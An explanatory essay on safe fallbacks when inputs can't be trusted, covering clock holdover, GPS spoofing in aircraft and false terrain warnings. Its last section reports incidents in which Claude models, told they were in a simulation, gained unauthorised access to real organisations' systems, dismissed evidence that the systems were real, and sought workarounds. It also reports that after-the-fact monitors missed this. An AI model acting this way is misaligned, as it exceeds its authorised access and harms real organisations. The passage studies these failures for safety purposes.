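Stopping is safe for a robot forklift, but stopping the refrigeration in a cold store ruins the food. Stopping can also be what an attacker wants. If one odd reading is enough to shut a system down, anyone who can produce one can stop it, as protesters in San Francisco did by putting traffic cones on robotaxis.

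The fixed compressor schedule is a better fallback because an intruder who forces the agent to use it only raises the electricity bill. The schedule still needs a clock, so if the agent doubts the clock, it could run the compressors continuously, which costs more but needs neither the clock nor the thermometer. It could also start the fallback immediately and send in an engineer with a separate thermometer.

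### Holdover

Holdover means running on a local clock or an inertial estimate after rejecting the outside signal. The system starts from the last values it trusted, and its error grows from there. For a clock, the error after time $t$ is roughly

$$x(t) = x_0 + y_0\,t + \tfrac{1}{2} D\,t^2$$

where $x_0$ is the error at the start, $y_0$ is the error in the oscillator's rate and $D$ is how fast that rate changes.

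Meinberg's *Time Synchronization* (2024) works through a case in which a clock must stay within 5 microseconds for four hours (14,400 seconds). One of the company's mid-range oscillators, a quartz crystal in a small oven, starts 0.05 microseconds off. Its rate is wrong by $10^{-11}$ and changes by $5.79 \times 10^{-14}$ per second. In microseconds, the three terms come to

$$0.05 + 0.14 + 6.00 \approx 6.2$$

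so this oscillator isn't good enough. It passes the limit after about three hours and 35 minutes. Nearly all of the error comes from the last term, which quadruples when the time doubles. The table applies the same formula to other periods and oscillators.

| Oscillator | Error after 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal without an oven | 7.7 µs | 121 µs | 4,300 µs |
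| Crystal in an oven, mid-range | 0.46 µs | 6.2 µs | 217 µs |
| Crystal in an oven, better grade | 0.09 µs | 0.67 µs | 22 µs |
| Rubidium atomic clock | 0.05 µs | 0.08 µs | 0.57 µs |

How long holdover is safe depends on the task. For 5G phone networks, ITSF's *Techniques for Achieving 24 hour Holdover in 5G Networks* (2019) uses a limit of 1.1 microseconds. A crystal oscillator without an oven stayed within that limit for 37 minutes, and one with an oven for three hours and 25 minutes. Both stayed within it for more than 24 hours when the network supplied a steady rate to follow. The cold store can safely use holdover for much longer. By the formula, even the worst oscillator in the table would take almost four months to drift by a minute, which would hardly matter for a night tariff.

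This assumes the clock was right when holdover began. If a false signal had already pushed the mid-range oscillator's rate off by one part in a billion, the error after four hours would be about 20 microseconds instead of six. The device therefore has to work out when the signal first went wrong and go back to values from before then.

### Protection levels

A system in holdover needs to know when its possible error has become too large. Navigation engineers use a protection level, which is a stated bound on undetected error. If $e$ is the true error and $p$ is a very small agreed risk, the protection level PL must satisfy

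$$P\big(|e| > \mathrm{PL} \text{ and no alarm}\big) \leq p$$

A system is fit for a task only while the protection level (PL) is below the task's alert limit. In the simplest case, errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a risk of one in ten million, PL is about $5.33\sigma$, so a standard deviation of 3 metres gives a PL of about 16 metres.

That bound is reliable only if its assumptions hold. One is that the errors follow the assumed distribution. Another is about how many sources can fail at once. OPSGROUP, an association for people who work in international flying, explains this second assumption for aircraft in its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), a workgroup of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others. An aircraft's systems use a GPS position only if the receiver's own integrity limit is valid. The traditional check behind that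 limit assumes that only one satellite is faulty, so a receiver fooled by a full set of false signals can output a bound of 16 metres while its position is wrong by 50 km.

Newer flight computers look for the most accurate source, and OPSGROUP warns that they can choose a spoofed receiver because it reports high integrity. A system in holdover that reports its error accurately is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its stated error keeps growing. Once a system doubts a source, it should exclude that source from the comparison, however small its reported error.

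The US government's framework for resilient position and timing equipment builds on the same idea of a bound. CISA's *Federal Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Services Acquisitions Guidance* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency, summarises its four levels:

1. The equipment can recover once the threat has gone.
2. It keeps working during the threat, but its error may grow without limit.
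3. It keeps working and its error stays within a known bound. False data from one source can't corrupt another.
4. It works as well as usual, using sources based on different technologies.

Dreifus (2024) points out in *Demonstration of Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Resilience Concepts* that a free-running clock can drift without limit, so holdover alone doesn't reach level 3. Correcting the clock against a second outside source can bound the error. Dreifus also describes a working timing system that does this with several receivers and clocks and quarantines suspect sources. When a common-mode threat affected the outside sources, the isolated internal clock was unaffected.

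CISA's guidance is voluntary, and there is still no finished standard that a buyer could hold a manufacturer to. The engineering body IEEE began writing one, P1952, in 2021. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Resilient Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Research and Development Update* (2026) said in April 2026 that voting on it was expected to start soon, and ATIS's *Industry Update on the IEEE P1952 Standard* (2026) still described P1952 as ongoing in May.

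### How one false position spreads through an aircraft

Keeping sources separate is difficult in an aircraft because many instruments use the same receiver. OPSGROUP counts at least 16 essential systems that depend on GPS.

| System | What can happen after spoofing |
|---|---|
| Flight computer | The map shifts, and the aircraft may drift or turn off its route |
| Clock | It shows a time or date in the past or future |
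| Text link to controllers | The ground system rejects messages because their time is wrong |
| Terrain warning | It compares a false position and altitude with its map and tells the crew to pull up |
| Weather radar | Some models take their position from the terrain warning system, and crews report that storms fail to appear |

The false position can also disable the instruments that would expose it. A flight computer looks up the locations of ground beacons, and if its calculated position is in another country, it rejects the nearby beacons as too distant. Some newer inertial systems blend in GPS data, so they can fail too, although they also calculate a purely inertial position that spoofing doesn't affect. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, reports that some aircraft prioritize satellite data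 even while the inertial and radio positions are still correct.

Crews can't easily isolate the GPS receiver from the aircraft's other systems. According to OPSGROUP, deselecting GPS in the flight computer neither turns off the receiver nor protects the terrain warning system, though many crews believe it does both.

Knowing when the danger has passed is also hard. A spoofer can leave an aircraft's receiver with false orbital data, bearing a future time stamp, for satellites that are still below the horizon. When the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver picks up real satellites and appears to have recovered. When the other satellites rise hours later, the receiver keeps the false data for them because the time stamp makes it look newer than the genuine data, and the calculated position gets steadily worse.

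OPSGROUP thinks this scenario is plausible and could explain the erratic track that a Delhi to Newark flight reported on 1 August 2024, long after it had left the spoofed area. The remedy is to wipe the receiver's memory completely, since an ordinary restart can leave the false data in place. Even level 1 of the US framework requires that people be able to clear the equipment's memory.

### Warnings that crews stop believing

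A false terrain warning tells the crew to climb at once. In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA reports that such warnings have occurred in cruise, descent, approach and landing, and that some led to steep climbs not coordinated with controllers. Terrain warnings also take priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a crew that obeys a false one may get less help avoiding a collision. One control centre told OPSGROUP that spoofing caused 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs in the first seven months of 2024.

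The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), says the pilot can either ignore the warning or follow the checklist and fly the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. The spoken warnings may repeat, and the crew can't mute them or turn them down.

Suppose, for illustration, that crews get one false terrain warning for every genuine one, and then false warnings become ten times as common. The chance that a warning is genuine falls from 50% to 9%, so crews are right to become more sceptical. But climbing is still the better choice if hitting a mountain is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary climb, which it is in most situations. A blanket rule is difficult because at cruising altitude there are usually no mountains to hit, and a sudden climb can stall the aircraft or injure people in the cabin.

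OPSGROUP reports that false warnings are now so common that crews are suspicious of warnings and react late. IFALPA cautions that a pilot who has had a false warning may be tempted to ignore a similar real one. The FAA's current guide for pilots also lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026). These concerns rest mainly on incident reports, surveys and professional judgement, so it is hard to know how much slower crews have become. In 2024 the business aviation association NBAA thought spoofing had so far been more of a nuisance than a serious safety problem.

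Knowing which warnings to doubt would help more than general scepticism. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA's March 2026 revision added detail on the signs of interference, such as time shifts and positions that disagree. A crew that sees the clock jump has a specific reason to doubt the terrain map. Spoofing doesn't affect the basic terrain warning, which uses a radio altimeter to measure height, so the crew should still believe it.

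When a crew can't navigate, it can ask a controller to guide the aircraft by radar. This works well for one aircraft, but a spoofer affects every aircraft in range. At the same control centre, 382 aircraft needed such help in seven months. Each request makes the controller responsible for another aircraft's navigation and leaves less attention for the rest. EASA therefore advises control centres to reassess regularly how much traffic they can handle, and airlines to carry enough fuel for longer approaches.

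An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the nearest equivalent during landing is a missed approach, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. IFALPA calls this safe if a satellite-guided approach raises an alert in cloud, provided that the missed approach doesn't also rely on satellites. OPSGROUP cautions that a missed approach is harder when several systems have failed at once, and that false warnings have caused crews to abandon landings.

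### Models that had been told they were in a simulation

Pilots near a conflict zone expect their instruments to be wrong, but an AI agent may not expect the same of what its operators tell it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

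The false premise was an ordinary mistake, not an attack. But it worked like a false position reading for a drone that may fly only inside a boundary, because what the models were allowed to do depended on whether their surroundings were simulated.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, received plenty of evidence that the system was real, not simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of them. It had mostly described the evidence as part of the simulation or not considered whether the system was real.

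A strong initial belief doesn't justify explaining away contrary evidence. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent pieces of evidence that are each twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it should now be about 91% sure that it is in the real world. If it instead explains away each piece as it arrives, it will stay 99% sure that it is in a simulation, however much evidence it sees.

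Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged far more often that its target might be real, but it was about as likely to go ahead as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

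Doubt therefore wasn't enough, because it didn't change what the model did. In several places, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. It is safer to ask whether a step would be acceptable in both cases. The fixed compressor schedule, for example, is acceptable whether or not the probe is right.

Messages restating the limits of the task helped, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, and 40% of the time when the message came three steps earlier.

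A second model, used only for internal research, did test whether its surroundings were real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped, though it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

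A monitor can inherit the false premise of the agent it checks, which is a common-mode error. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

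Giving the research model a safe way to stop produced the most encouraging result. The model's original target had shut down partway through the task, and the model had gone looking for another. In replays, Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four steps every time when the replay started where the target disappeared, but within ten steps only 40% of the time when the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

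As with any way of stopping an agent, someone who can make the surroundings look broken can use an exit like this to make the agent quit. That does little harm in a test, but an agent that keeps food cold would need to start a safe cooling schedule before it quits.
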